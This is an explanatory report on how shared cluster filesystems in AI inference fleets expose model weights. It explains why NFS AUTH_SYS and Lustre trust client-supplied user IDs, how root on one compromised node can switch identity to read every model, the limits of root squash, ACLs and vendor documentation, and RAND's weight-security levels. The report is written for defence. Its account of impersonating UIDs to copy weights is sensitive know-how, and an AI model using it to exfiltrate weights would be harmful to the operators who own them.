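# How shared cluster filesystems expose AI model weights

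## Why inference fleets keep model weights on shared storage

A shared cluster filesystem is storage that many machines reach over a network and use as if it were a local disk. Research computing centres have run such systems for decades, and companies that serve AI models now store the models on them. This is convenient, but an intruder who takes over one machine may be able to read files meant for the others, because the designers of most of these filesystems assumed every machine in the cluster could be trusted.

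Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they are stored in files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model with standard software, even if a password is changed afterwards.

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes. Mistral-7B, with about 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up some 15 GB, and Llama 70B more than 140 GB, according to DigitalOcean's *LLM Model Storage with NFS* (2025). Newer models use fewer bytes per parameter but have many more parameters. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 805 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, or about half a byte each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) puts its download at 1.56 TB. These are all open-weight models that anyone can download, so nobody needs to steal them, but their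 sizes are a useful measure because companies seldom publish the file sizes of closed models.

### What a node reads when it starts

A serving fleet is the group of machines that load models and answer users' requests. Each machine is a node, usually with several GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic. A node that has just started cannot answer requests until all the model's weights are in GPU memory. But if a model is too large for one node, the operator splits it across several, and each node reads only its own part.

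*InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) divides this start-up into three stages for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. First, vLLM starts its processes and prepares the GPUs. Then it reads the weights from disk into the machine's main memory and copies them to the GPUs. Last, it sets aside working memory and compiles code. For a 30-billion-parameter model, these stages took 26, 58 and 23 seconds. The whole start-up took around 50 seconds for popular models below 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those near 70 billion and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion.

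The share of that wait spent reading weights varies widely. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) measured a 74.3-second cold start for a 7-billion-parameter model, of which loading the weights took 6.9 seconds. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* reports that a 554 GiB model took about 76 minutes to load from a shared filesystem before tuning. Reading the weights therefore adds little to the wait for small models on good storage, but for the largest models it can take so long that adding a node during a traffic spike doesn't help.

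Nodes load model weights often, because operators start new nodes when traffic rises, replace ones that crash, unload idle models and reload them on request, and roll out new versions. vLLM reads the files once and does not read the disk again while it serves, as Red Hat notes in an account of a customer's system. A node therefore needs read access for only a few minutes, but it usually keeps that access for as long as it runs.

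### Servers, clients and permissions

In file sharing, the server is the machine that holds the files and the client is the one that requests them. An inference node is therefore a client, even though it acts as a server to the model's users. A share is a directory tree that many machines can use over the network. In NFS, the Network File System, an export is a directory that a server offers, with rules on which machines may use it. Mounting a share attaches it to a machine's own directory tree, so programs can read it like a local disk. In DigitalOcean's tutorial, mounting the share takes only a network address and a path, and vLLM then opens a folder under `/models` as it would any other.

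Unix systems, including Linux, identify each user by a number, the UID, and each group of users by another, the GID. Each file has the UID of its owner, the GID of its group and mode bits, which set read, write and execute permissions separately for the owner, the group and everyone else. If a weights file has mode 640, its owner can read and write it, members of its group can only read it, and other users can do neither.

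Root, the account with UID 0, has full control of a machine. It can read a file on a local disk regardless of the file's mode bits, and it can start a program under any other user's UID. This is tolerable when the files and the root account belong to the same machine. On a share, the files belong to a server and the root account to a client, and the client usually supplies the UID to the server.

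### How NFS, Lustre and Alluxio deliver a file

NFS is the oldest and simplest of the three. When a program opens a file, the client's operating system asks the server to look up the name, and the server returns a handle, a short identifier for that file. The client then sends read requests, each specifying the handle, a starting position and a number of bytes, and the server checks permissions and sends the data. In the basic design a single server handles every request, so its network connection limits how many nodes can load weights at once. Storage vendors avoid this limit by putting many machines behind one NFS service. The client also keeps recently read data in spare memory, so a second program on the same node may be able to read the same data without contacting the server.

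Lustre, which comes from supercomputing, keeps file names, permissions and layouts on metadata servers and file contents on storage servers. According to Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Architecture for Admins*, a client reading a file asks a metadata server to open it, receives a list of which storage targets hold which pieces, and fetches those pieces directly from the storage servers, in parallel if there are several. One machine therefore checks permissions and another sends the data. Spreading a file over several targets makes it faster to read. On a small Lustre system with four targets, NVIDIA measured about 2 GB/s for a file kept on one target and 6.4 GB/s for the same file spread over all four. Lustre Wiki's *Understanding Lustre Internals* reports production systems with more than 50,000 clients.

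Alluxio is a cache. The permanent copy of the weights stays in a backing store, typically an object store such as Amazon's S3, which programs reach by web requests instead of by mounting it. In the open-source version, which Alluxio's *Architecture* describes, a master keeps the directory tree and workers keep the data. A client looks up a file's location on the master and reads the file from a worker. If no worker has it, one fetches it from the backing store, keeps a copy and sends it to the client, so the client never contacts the backing store. The current enterprise version has no master. Each client computes from the file's path which worker is responsible, and the workers run on the compute nodes and use their local disks. Programs see an ordinary directory through FUSE, a Linux interface that lets a normal program act as a filesystem. If a worker fails in this version, Alluxio says,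 the FUSE client reads from the backing store directly. Client nodes therefore need access to the backing store in the enterprise version but not in the open-source one, which affects who can read which data.

### Why operators choose a share

With shared storage, the operator downloads the model once, and every later start reads it over the internal network. In DigitalOcean's tutorial, a second copy of the 15 GB model starts in about 45 seconds. Otherwise, each node would download the model from the internet when it starts. Red Hat estimates that this would take an hour and a half for a model of more than a trillion parameters over a gigabit connection. Ten new nodes would compete for that connection, and a crashed node could not restart if the download site were down or limiting the rate.

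NetEase Games, which runs language models for in-game characters and internal tools, published production figures in an article for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. In one representative workload, model loading took 42 minutes when nodes read directly from storage in another region. An Alluxio cache cut that to 14 minutes. The company then added Fluid, software that manages such caches and can fill them before a node starts, and the time fell to 3 minutes. Further tuning brought two services to about one minute, sometimes under 30 seconds. A fleet with storage in its own region would gain less, because the 42-minute baseline included cross-region reads. NetEase also saves cache memory by keeping common base models in one place for several teams, so nodes working for different teams read from the same store.

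Fireworks AI, which sells inference, had a similar problem on a larger scale. Its models range from 70 GB to over 1 TB, and a single rollout can start more than 100 copies at once. When all the copies loaded from object storage together, the storage provider throttled them, and loading took at least 20 minutes and sometimes over an hour. With Alluxio caching models on the GPU nodes' own disks, models above 800 GB load in two to three minutes and the cache delivers about 2 PB a day, so reading a terabyte in a few minutes is normal in a fleet like this. Fireworks supplied these measurements, but they were published in a customer story by Alluxio, which sells the product.

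Shared storage needs tuning to reach this speed. NVIDIA's 76-minute load fell to about 5 minutes only after engineers spread the files over more storage targets and switched to a loader that makes many large reads at once. Loading can also slow down when many nodes read at the same time. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *ExaServe* that start-up took more than 600 seconds longer when 256 nodes of the Aurora supercomputer read one small model directly from Lustre. In their system, one node reads the files and broadcasts them to the other nodes' memory. AWS's *Preloading models to high speed local storage to accelerate LLM startup* describes a team that instead copies the model from a shared Lustre volume to each node's local disk before serving begins. Both designs keep the master copy on the share.

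### How common the pattern is

Shared volumes are a documented way to serve models in production. NVIDIA's documentation page *Model Caching* describes how to use them with Dynamo, the company's software for serving models across many machines. The operator creates a volume that many containers can mount at once, on NFS, CephFS (another cluster filesystem) or a cloud provider's equivalent, runs a one-time job to download the model, and mounts the volume in every worker. NVIDIA calls this "the pattern used by all Dynamo recipes today". The same page recommends a different method for large clusters, in which a new worker copies the weights from the GPU memory of a worker that already has them. If no worker has them, the new one loads them from storage, which may well be a shared volume.

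AWS similarly recommends mounting its storage services as volumes for models, including S3, Lustre and two file services. Red Hat's customer, a large manufacturer, mounts one NFS volume on every GPU node. Google Cloud's *Overview of storage services for AI and ML workloads in AI Hypercomputer* instead ranks object storage with a fast cache first for inference models and its managed Lustre second. Servers can also read weights directly from an object store. AWS's *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS* reports that moving 60 to 200 GiB from S3 into GPU memory takes 80 to 460 seconds at default settings.

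There seems to be no published survey of how many serving fleets keep their weights on a share. The closest is a poll of 504 enterprises that run AI on their own infrastructure, which Speciale (2026) summarises for the storage vendor Scality in *Research finds object storage underpins 91% of private AI deployments in production*. Object storage came out slightly ahead of file storage. The analyst firm Freeform Dynamics carried out the poll, but Scality sells object storage. The poll is also weak evidence on weights in particular, because its questions covered AI data of every kind and its sample left out companies that work entirely in the cloud. Vendors' manuals and customer accounts show that keeping weights on a share is normal, but they don't show whether most fleets do it.

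### An example fleet

A fleet of 500 nodes might serve ten models, with fifty nodes for each and all ten sets of weights on one share that every node mounts in full. If each model is the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share holds about 8 TB, and each node needs a tenth of that at a time. The operator has good reason to keep the rest accessible because demand shifts during the day, and a node that serves one model at noon can serve another in the evening without anyone changing the storage settings.

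An attacker who gains root on one node can take the model that node serves, because its weights are in the machine's own memory, where the file server can't protect them. The other nine models are only on the share. The node doesn't currently need them, but it has the share mounted over a network built to deliver them fast. At the 6.4 GB/s that NVIDIA measured on its small Lustre system, 8 TB would take about 21 minutes to copy. The remaining questions are whether the file server would let a node read models it has never served, and what the operator could change to prevent that.

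## How a file server decides who may read a file

An NFS server decides whether to answer a read request based on the network address the request came from and the user and group numbers it contains. Red Hat's *Securing NFS* describes these as the two traditional controls. The server restricts which machines may mount which directories, then applies file permissions to remote users as it would to local ones. The second control is weaker because the client supplies the numbers and, in the default configuration, the server can't verify them.

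### What a read request contains

Suppose a vLLM process on one node of the example fleet starts to load model A. It runs under UID 2001 and opens a weights file under `/models/model-a`. The node's operating system looks up the path, requests this user's access rights from the server, and then sends read requests. At 1 MB each, loading a 15 GB model takes about 15,000 read requests.

Each of these requests carries a credential, a short record of who is asking. NFS runs on top of RPC, a general protocol for calling procedures on another machine, and RPC allows several kinds of credential. The traditional kind is AUTH_SYS, also called AUTH_UNIX. According to the manual page *exports(5)*, Linux servers still use it by default, under the name `sys`, and it has no cryptographic security. *Remote Procedure Call Protocol Version 2* (Thurlow, 2009), the current RPC standard, defines the five fields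 of an AUTH_SYS credential.

| Field | Contents | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `stamp` | An arbitrary number that the client may generate | 81234 |
| `machinename` | The client's name, up to 255 characters | gpu-node-17 |
| `uid` | The UID the process is running under | 2001 |
| `gid` | The main GID of the process | 2001 |
| `gids` | Up to 16 further groups | 5001 |

On an honest node, the operating system fills in the last three fields correctly, since an ordinary process can't choose its own UID. RPC also has a slot for a verifier, data the server could use to validate the credential. AUTH_SYS leaves that slot empty, which is why Thurlow calls the scheme "known to be insecure". Under the standard, services that let clients modify data should not use it. That warning doesn't cover read-only shares, but a false UID works just as well for reading as for writing.

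As a partial safeguard, Linux servers by default accept AUTH_SYS requests only from ports below 1024. Unix systems traditionally reserve these ports for root, so an ordinary program can't forge NFS requests with another user's UID. Eisler (1999), in *NFS Version 2 and Version 3 Security Issues*, considered this weak protection because many operating systems don't restrict ports and the person at a desktop machine can usually become root. He accepted that it might work in rare cases where the administrator is certain that the clients are trusted and under control. Inference nodes in a locked data centre come closer to meeting that condition than desktops do. The port check can stop an intruder who has only the inference process's account, but not one who has root. Some container software also removes this protection by letting ordinary processes use the reserved ports.

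The people who maintain NFS now treat this as a problem. *Security for the NFSv4 Protocols* (Noveck, 2026), a draft revision of the standards for the current version of NFS, separates identification, which is stating who is asking, from authentication, which is proving it. AUTH_SYS provides only identification. The March version of the draft calls it a mistake that earlier standards listed AUTH_SYS as optional without a warning, and says that clients continued to use it heavily. The draft advises against unprotected AUTH_SYS but doesn't ban it, because the working group doesn't want to declare existing systems non-compliant. AUTH_SYS requests still identify users by number, even though NFSv4 can show a file's owner as a name, which looks like a stronger form of identity.

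### The check on the machine

Before any process can open the file, the node must mount the share. In NFS version 3, the client sends a directory path to the server's mount service. If the server accepts the request, it returns a file handle of at most 64 bytes and a list of the credential types it will take (Callaghan, 1995, *NFS Version 3 Protocol Specification*). With one such type, AUTH_SYS, the client never presents a password.

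The server decides from its exports file. A line for the example fleet might be:

`/models 10.20.0.0/22(ro)`

This offers `/models` read-only to every machine with an address in one block. The administrator could instead list single hosts, a pattern of host names, a named group of hosts, or an asterisk for everyone. A /22 block contains 1,024 addresses, enough for 500 nodes, but the server will also admit any other machine in the block. An operator who adds and removes nodes every day has good reason to prefer the block, since a list of 500 names would need editing each time.

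The server identifies the machine by the request's source address and ignores the name in the credential. If the exports file lists host names, the check also depends on DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. Red Hat warns that an attacker who controls the DNS server can make a permitted name point to an unauthorised machine, and that wildcards may match more machines than the administrator intended.

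Eisler also described several servers that checked the client machine only when it mounted a share. Such a server couldn't withdraw the client's access afterward, and an outsider who stole or guessed a file handle could skip the check altogether. Eisler recommended checking the machine on every request, as the Linux server now does.

All 500 nodes in the example fleet pass the exports check. The exports line specifies which machines may mount a directory but not which model each node is supposed to serve, so only the file permissions can separate one model from another.

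### The check on the user

The server checks the UID and GIDs in the credential against the file's owner, group and mode bits. If the UID matches the owner, only the owner's bits apply. If not, and any GID matches the file's group, only the group's bits apply. Otherwise, the bits for other users apply. The user also needs permission to pass through each directory on the path.

The NFSv3 standard doesn't strictly define how a server checks permissions. The server should generally do what its operating system does for local users, with some exceptions that *Permission issues* in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia reproduces from the standard. A local system checks permission when a program opens a file, but an NFSv3 server doesn't track open files, so it has to check on every read. If the owner changes the mode bits while the file is open, the next read could fail. To prevent this, the server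 should give the owner access regardless of the mode bits.

The other exception matters more for weights. The server can't distinguish an ordinary read from a client fetching a program to run it, so it accepts execute permission in place of read permission. If an administrator sets a weights file to mode 711 to stop other users from reading it, those users can still read it through any server that follows the standard's advice.

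Because the server checks permissions on every read, a change to them can take effect in the middle of a load. Repeating the check doesn't make the requester's identity any more certain, because all 15,000 checks use a number supplied by the client.

### Lustre relies on the same numbers

In Lustre, the metadata server decides whether a user may read a file when a client opens it. According to *Integrating Lustre with User Security Administration* (Gouge, 2015), users get their UIDs when they log in on the compute nodes, without involving the filesystem, and they never log in to a Lustre server. When a program then reads or writes, the Lustre client passes the UID and GID to the metadata server for the permission check.

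Lustre "relies on the uids sent to the server by the client", Rick (2025) wrote on its mailing list, in reply to an administrator who had asked how to make the server authenticate users before letting them in. He explained that in basic setups, the servers have the same list of users as the clients, perhaps from a shared directory service such as LDAP. For anyone who needs more, he pointed to shared keys and Kerberos, which are optional additions.

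Lustre handles groups differently from NFS. Its metadata server can run a helper program, the identity upcall, that looks up which groups a UID belongs to. According to *Programming Interfaces*, a chapter of the Lustre manual, if the program doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the server continues without the extra groups. If the administrator turns the lookup off, the server uses only the UID, the GID and one further group, all supplied by the client. With the lookup on, the server uses its own record of group membership, but it still searches that record by the UID in the request.

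Lustre can also translate the numbers. It identifies each client by its NID, which combines a network address with a network type, and its nodemap feature uses the NID to assign the client to a policy group. Lustre makes this assignment only once, when the client connects (Buisson, 2025, *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*). Nodemap was originally meant to let several sites share a filesystem when the same UID referred to different people at each site. A flow chart in *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef, 2025) shows how the server handles a number sent by a client. If the administrator has marked the client's group as trusted, the server uses the number unchanged. Otherwise, it translates the number if the group has an entry for it and substitutes an unprivileged user if not.

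Nodemaps can narrow the range of identities a client can use, but they don't establish which user on that client sent a request. Google Cloud's *IP-based access control* describes address-based checks on the company's managed Lustre service as best effort and not a security guarantee, and tells customers to rely on firewall rules first.

### Why permissions on weights end up coarse

A file has only one group, so if three teams use the same base model, the operator must either create a fourth group containing the members of all three or open the file to everybody. NetEase has this problem with its shared base models.

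Containers make owner permissions hard to use. NFS permissions work as people expect only if the client and server use the same UIDs, which according to *exports(5)* "is not always true". One inference image may run as root, another as UID 1000, and a third under a UID the platform assigns when the container starts. None of these has to match the account that owns the files, and the quickest fix for a mismatch is to make the weights readable by everyone.

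Another fix is the `all_squash` setting, which makes the server treat every user as the same unprivileged one. Red Hat says administrators often do something like this to limit risk, or make the share read-only. Neither isolates models from each other. With `all_squash`, the server has only one user to check against the mode bits, so it can't let model A's process read a file while refusing model B's. A read-only share stops an intruder from altering weights but not from copying them.

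Jobs that download models also tend to leave the files readable by every user. A Linux process creates new files with whatever permissions its umask allows, and the common umask of 022 produces mode 644, which gives everyone read access. The model loads without an error on the first attempt, so the operator has no immediate reason to tighten the mode.

An operator who wants to separate models would probably first think of creating one group per model, but an AUTH_SYS credential has room for only 16 groups beyond the user's primary group. If an account belongs to 20 such groups, the client has to leave out four. Dell's *NFS Users Who Belong To More Than 16 groups Can Be Denied* describes servers that refuse a user who is entitled to read a file, or that admit the user on one occasion and refuse on another. Occasionally, the server instead admits a member of a group that the file excludes.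 This could happen with mode 604, for instance, which denies access to the file's group but lets everyone else read, because the server treats a user whose group is missing from the request as "everyone else".

The FreeBSD mailing-list discussion *anyone running with ngroups increased from 16?* points out that the limit comes from AUTH_SYS itself and affects NFSv4 as well as NFSv3. It suggests that the server ignore the client's list and look up the user's groups in its own records. This works as long as the server and clients have the same records. In a container fleet they may well differ, because operators often assign groups to a container on the node, and the server's records don't include those groups.

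The limit on groups hardly affects a process that serves one model, because it needs only one group. It does affect accounts that read many models, such as one used to benchmark all of them or copy them to local disks. It also affects an operator who runs every serving process under one shared account so that any node can load any model. That account would need a group for each model, and anyone using it could read every model anyway.

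### One file under three settings

Suppose the download job owns the weights file for model B, and every directory on the path to it is open. All the processes below run on honest nodes that are allowed to mount the share. The last process runs as root in a container, but the server treats it as an unprivileged user because of root squash.

| Process | Mode 644 | Mode 640, group `models` | Mode 640, group `model-b` |
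|---|---|---|---|
| Download job, the owner | Can read | Can read | Can read |
| Server for model B | Can read | Can read | Can read |
| Server for model A | Can read | Can read | Cannot read |
| Monitoring agent | Can read | Cannot read | Cannot read |
| Container running as root | Can read | Cannot read | Cannot read |

Mode 644 lets every user read the file, so the only barrier is the list of admitted machines. Mode 640 with a single `models` group keeps out the monitoring agent and any other program that doesn't need to read the weights. But all ten models' serving processes belong to that group, so each can read all ten sets of weights. Mode 640 also breaks serving containers that run as root, which may be why some operators go back to 644.

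Of the three settings, only a group per model separates the models. It helps most against an intruder who exploits a bug in the inference software and gains that process's account but not root. The node's operating system still writes the process's true UID and groups into each request, so an intruder in model A's process can't read model B. The operator has to maintain ten groups, and when a node switches from A to B in the evening, the new process has to start with B's group. A benchmarking account that belongs to all ten groups fits within the AUTH_SYS limit, but twenty models would put it over.

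### What access control lists add

An access control list (ACL) adds entries to a file, each giving permissions to a particular user or group. The ACL for model B could give access to its serving account, the benchmarking account and two research teams without a new group containing them all. Because an entry can specify a UID, the benchmarking account doesn't have to belong to a group for every model, so the 16-group limit no longer affects it.

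Support for ACLs over NFS is uneven. NFS versions 2 and 3 have no way to manage ACLs, so Sun, which created NFS, wrote a separate protocol for them. The IETF draft that documents this protocol, *NFS ACL Protocol* (2026), says Linux adopted it too. Red Hat's *File Permissions* says its Linux supports ACLs over NFS by default. NFSv4 has its own ACLs, but Noveck writes that the standards left so much optional that a client can't find out which parts a server supports. Some members of the working group want to match Windows ACLs, and others have no interest in building that. An operator who plans to depend on ACLs should test them on the actual server.

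Even an ACL that works perfectly only changes what the server compares the request with, so a more careful list of permitted users doesn't stop a client that can claim to be any of them. An entry for UID 2002 admits any request with 2002 in its `uid` field, from any machine that may use the export, whether or not model B's process sent it. An entry for a group has the same weakness if the server takes the groups from the request. Noveck writes that an imposter client can have its requests carried out as whichever user it designates.

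Noveck's draft would let servers accept AUTH_SYS only from machines that have proved their identity, for instance with TLS certificates, and that the server can trust to identify their users correctly. It excludes isolated networks trusted enough that every node could have the same root password, where many of the practices it warns against are acceptable. Shared filesystems developed in clusters somewhat like that. An inference fleet can be just as uniform, but its nodes constantly process input from strangers, so the operator has less reason to assume that none of the 500 will be compromised.

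## What root on one client can read, and what root squash changes

An intruder with root on one inference node can usually read every model on the share, because root can start a program under any UID and the server accepts the UID it receives. Root squash, the usual setting for limiting a client's root, affects only UID 0 and GID 0.

### How root takes another user's identity

In the example fleet, model A's process on gpu-node-17 can't read model B's weights if they have mode 640 and the group `model-b`. But root on that node can change its UID and join any group. Linux depends on this for ordinary tasks such as login, where a program starts as root and switches to the user's identity before it runs anything for that user.

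An intruder with root can use the same mechanism to start a program as UID 2002, the account that serves model B on other nodes. When the program opens model B's weights, the node's operating system writes UID 2002 and that account's groups into each request and sends it from a port below 1024. The server sends the data because each request comes from an admitted address and a reserved port, and names a user who may read the file. The intruder doesn't need to forge packets, steal a password or exploit a flaw in NFS. Only the source address distinguishes these requests from those of a node that serves model B.

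Giving the accounts unusual ID numbers doesn't help, because a directory listing shows each file's owner and group. Looking up groups on the server only helps a little, because it stops a client from falsely claiming that an account is in the `model-b` group, but the intruder can choose an account that is. Lustre has the same weakness, since its clients also supply the UID.

### What root squash changes

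Without root squash, an NFS server treats a client's root as its own, so mode bits don't restrict it. With root squash, the server replaces UID 0 and GID 0 with the IDs of an unprivileged user, 65534 by default on Linux. Linux NFS servers squash root unless the administrator turns this off. *exports(5)* describes turning it off as mainly useful for diskless clients, which keep even their system files on the server. The manual also warns that root squash leaves every other UID and GID unchanged, including ones that "might be equally sensitive".

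The security firm HvS-Consulting demonstrated this limit on a Debian server with default settings. Debian's file of password hashes belongs to root, but its mode, 640, lets its group, `shadow` (GID 42), read it. The firm first used a separate weakness to get outside the exported directory. Its tool then sent requests with GID 42, and the server returned the file even though root squash was on. This attack doesn't work on Red Hat's Linux because the file's owner and group are both 0. A weights file that belongs to root and the group `model-b` is exposed in the same way as Debian's password file.

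An operator could copy Red Hat's arrangement and make root the owner and group of the weights, with mode 640. Root squash would then keep the intruder from reading the weights, but it would also keep every serving process from loading the model. A process on a squashed client can read a file only if some UID or GID other than 0 gives it permission, and root on any of those clients can use the same UID or GID. Root squash therefore can't protect a file that the fleet needs to read.

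Root squash does protect files that only root should read, such as keys or configuration backups on the same share. It also stops a client's root from changing or deleting files simply by acting as root, including when a script or container runs as root by mistake. These are good reasons to leave it on. Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security* gives it a similarly narrow purpose, protection against a client's root acting as the filesystem's root, and leaves unauthorised or spoofed nodes to other features.

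### What squashing every user changes

`all_squash` gives every user the same identity, so an intruder gains nothing by changing UID on the client. But if the operator applies one rule to the whole fleet, that identity must be able to read all ten models, and the intruder can read them without impersonating anyone. *exports(5)* suggests the setting for public FTP directories, where every visitor may read the same files.

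Squashing all users can still protect other data on the share. Suppose a researcher keeps an unreleased checkpoint, a saved copy of a model in training, with mode 600. Under root squash, an intruder on an inference node can take the researcher's UID and read the checkpoint. With `all_squash`, no inference node can act as the researcher, so the server refuses the read request. The researcher then needs access from a separate group of machines, which the operator must keep small and well protected. An operator could also give each pool of nodes its own squashed identity, but this would restrict access by machine and need a separate rule for each pool.

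The table shows what root on one node can read when a single rule covers all 500 nodes. It assumes that each model has its own group and that no directory permissions block the path.

| Setting | Ten served models | Researcher's checkpoint, mode 600 | Root's private file, mode 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No squash | All ten, as root | Can read, as root | Can read, as root |
| Root squash, weights at mode 644 | All ten, under any UID | Can read, under the researcher's UID | Cannot read |
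| Root squash, weights at mode 640 | All ten, under each model's UID or GID | Can read, under the researcher's UID | Cannot read |
| All users squashed | All ten, under any UID | Cannot read | Cannot read |

Against root, changing the weights from mode 644 to 640 adds only one step, switching identity.

### What cloud providers document

Linux NFS servers turn root squash on by default, but the managed Lustre services from Google, Amazon and Oracle leave it off until the customer configures it. An operator who moves from a Linux NFS server to one of these services can therefore lose the protection without changing any setting.

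Google Cloud is the most explicit about the limits. It calls its checks "best effort" and advises customers not to let users become root, because root can create new accounts and install backdoors. With root squash on, the squashed user can by default still read and execute files on Google's service but not write to them. For weights with default permissions, the setting therefore prevents tampering but not copying. Customers can configure it only through the command line or the API, not the web console.

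Google Cloud also lets customers exempt trusted clients from root squash by IP address. A virtual machine with IP forwarding enabled can send packets under an address that isn't its own, and Google warns that users could do this to get around the squash rules. It tells customers to disable forwarding through an organisation-wide policy. An intruder who only wants the weights doesn't need to impersonate an exempt machine, since taking another UID is enough. Doing so would add access to root's private files and the ability to modify anything on the share.

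Google also advises customers to admit only trusted machines built from trusted images. Together with its firewall rules, this keeps untrusted machines away from the file server. It doesn't stop an intruder on an inference node, because the firewall has to let that node reach the server to load its own model.

AWS's current *Lustre root squash* documentation has no equivalent of Google's "best effort" warning. It explains that without root squash, root can bypass permission checks to read, modify or delete files, and says the feature can "prevent unauthorized access or deletion of data". But Amazon's feature also remaps only the root user, so it doesn't stop root from switching to another UID. An operator who read only Amazon's page could reasonably but wrongly conclude that root squash keeps a compromised node away from other models' weights.

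Root squash seems to have been designed for a milder problem than deliberate abuse. AWS's *Amazon FSx for Lustre now supports root squash* (2022) says that administrators often give people root on their machines so they can install software or change settings, and that without root squash this also gives them full access to the filesystem. Root squash works well for users who have root for maintenance and don't intend to abuse it.

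Amazon also lets administrators exempt clients from root squash by NID. They need some exemptions because changing permissions on the filesystem requires root. But an intruder on an exempt machine has unrestricted access, so inference nodes shouldn't be on the list. A careless range could easily include them. The sample range in AWS's documentation covers 2,295 addresses, over four times the size of the example fleet. Oracle allows up to ten exceptions, according to its *Updating File System Root Squash Configuration*, but each can also be a range.

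### How the risk grows with the fleet

If root on any node exposes every model, the safety of each model depends on all 500 nodes. Let *p* be the chance that an intruder gains root on a particular node within a year. The node escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the nodes are independent, all *N* of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one compromise is:

`1 − (1 − p)^N`

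For 500 nodes and *p* = 0.001, the chance is 39%. This value of *p* is only an illustration, and there seems to be no published rate of root compromises on inference nodes. Lowering *p* to 0.0001 reduces the chance to about 5%, while raising it to 0.01 increases the chance to over 99%.

Model B runs on fifty nodes. If only those nodes could read it, its yearly risk would be 4.9%. On the shared mount, the risk is 39% because the other 450 nodes can read the model too. A team that adds nodes for its own model therefore raises the risk to other teams' models.

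Nodes also differ in how well their owners maintain them. Adding a neglected test machine with a 5% chance of compromise would raise the total risk from 39% to about 42%, about as much as adding fifty ordinary nodes. Such a machine could have access even if it never serves a model, because the example fleet's exports line admits a whole block of addresses.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because all the nodes probably run the same operating system image and inference software. An attacker who finds a flaw in one can try it on the rest. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, reports that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack has fallen sharply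 since 2018, and that AI makes new attacks faster and cheaper to develop. It also describes weaknesses in the small management processors that let administrators control servers remotely. These processors share a management network, so an intruder there may be able to reach many nodes at once.

A flaw shared by every node can make the 39% too high or too low. If the 0.1% risk to each node came entirely from flaws that hit the whole fleet at once, the chance of at least one compromise would also be 0.1%. If the shared flaw adds to the nodes' separate risks, the chance rises above 39%. The table compares the shared mount with a fleet where each node can read only its own model. The last row adds a 2% yearly chance, also illustrative, that one attack gives an intruder root on every node.

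| Yearly chance | Every node can read all ten | Each node can read only its own |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model exposed | 39% | 39% |
| Model B exposed | 39% | 4.9% |
| All ten models exposed | 39% | Close to zero |
| All ten exposed, with the common attack added | 41% | 2% |

Separating the models reduces how much an intruder gets, but not the chance of losing at least one model, since every node still holds one worth stealing. A flaw shared by all the nodes removes part of that benefit, because an intruder who uses it to get root on every node can collect the models from the nodes that serve them. Such a flaw makes little difference with a shared mount, where root on one node was already enough to get all the models.

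### RAND's advice on copies and access

RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed more than 30 security and AI experts and set out five levels of protection for weights, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of controlled and monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them. A shared filesystem makes it easier to keep the copies on a few systems, but it can also give more people access to the weights.

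With a share, the operator can keep one master copy of each model and knows where to look for unusual reads. From SL2, RAND also forbids copying the weights into "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". A share only partly meets this requirement, because the file has a known location but is still an ordinary file that a client can duplicate with a copy command.

At SL3, which covers criminal groups and insiders, RAND rules out direct read access even for authorised users, because it makes copying trivial. People should work with the weights through software that returns the results they need, such as a model's answers, without handing over the files. RAND suggests limits on the number of people with each kind of access:

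- 100 people who can run their own code on the weights, with a cap on the output
- 50 people who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network
- 20 people who can make copies

An operator can't tell from file permissions how many people can copy the files on a share. Suppose three people belong to the group `model-b`, and forty engineers have root on inference nodes to repair the nodes. All forty can read model B by changing UID. Forty is twice RAND's limit for people who can make copies, and it leaves out anyone who can change the system image and so run a program as root on every node. The operator has to count everyone who can become root on any machine allowed to mount the share.

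SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Root on a client gets past mode bits, access control lists and root squash alike by choosing a suitable UID, so by RAND's definition they don't provide two independent layers against a compromised node.

Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND argues that restricted interfaces ease this conflict, because more people can use a model if few of them can read its files. That isn't possible on a fleet where every node mounts every model, since anyone with root on a node can read the files in full.

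However, RAND's limits are on the number of people with access, and the serving nodes still have to read the weights. Even at SL4, RAND allows a whole data centre to count as one protected system if the operator controls its connections to the outside. A serving fleet and its file share could fit within that boundary. A compromised node would also be inside it, so the boundary could make it harder to send the weights out but wouldn't stop the node from reading them.

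### Later guidance

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for SL5 inference sites that it says organisations can build with proven technology. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Because it also requires fixed software and limited connectivity, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most commercial fleets change too often to use this design.

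Guidance for ordinary data centres is less specific. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* advises operators to treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system with strong access controls. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, in which the system authenticates and authorises every user, device and application instead of trusting whatever is on the internal network. They say it should prevent an attacker from stealing a model even if one component is compromised. A share that accepts any UID from an admitted client doesn't meet that standard.

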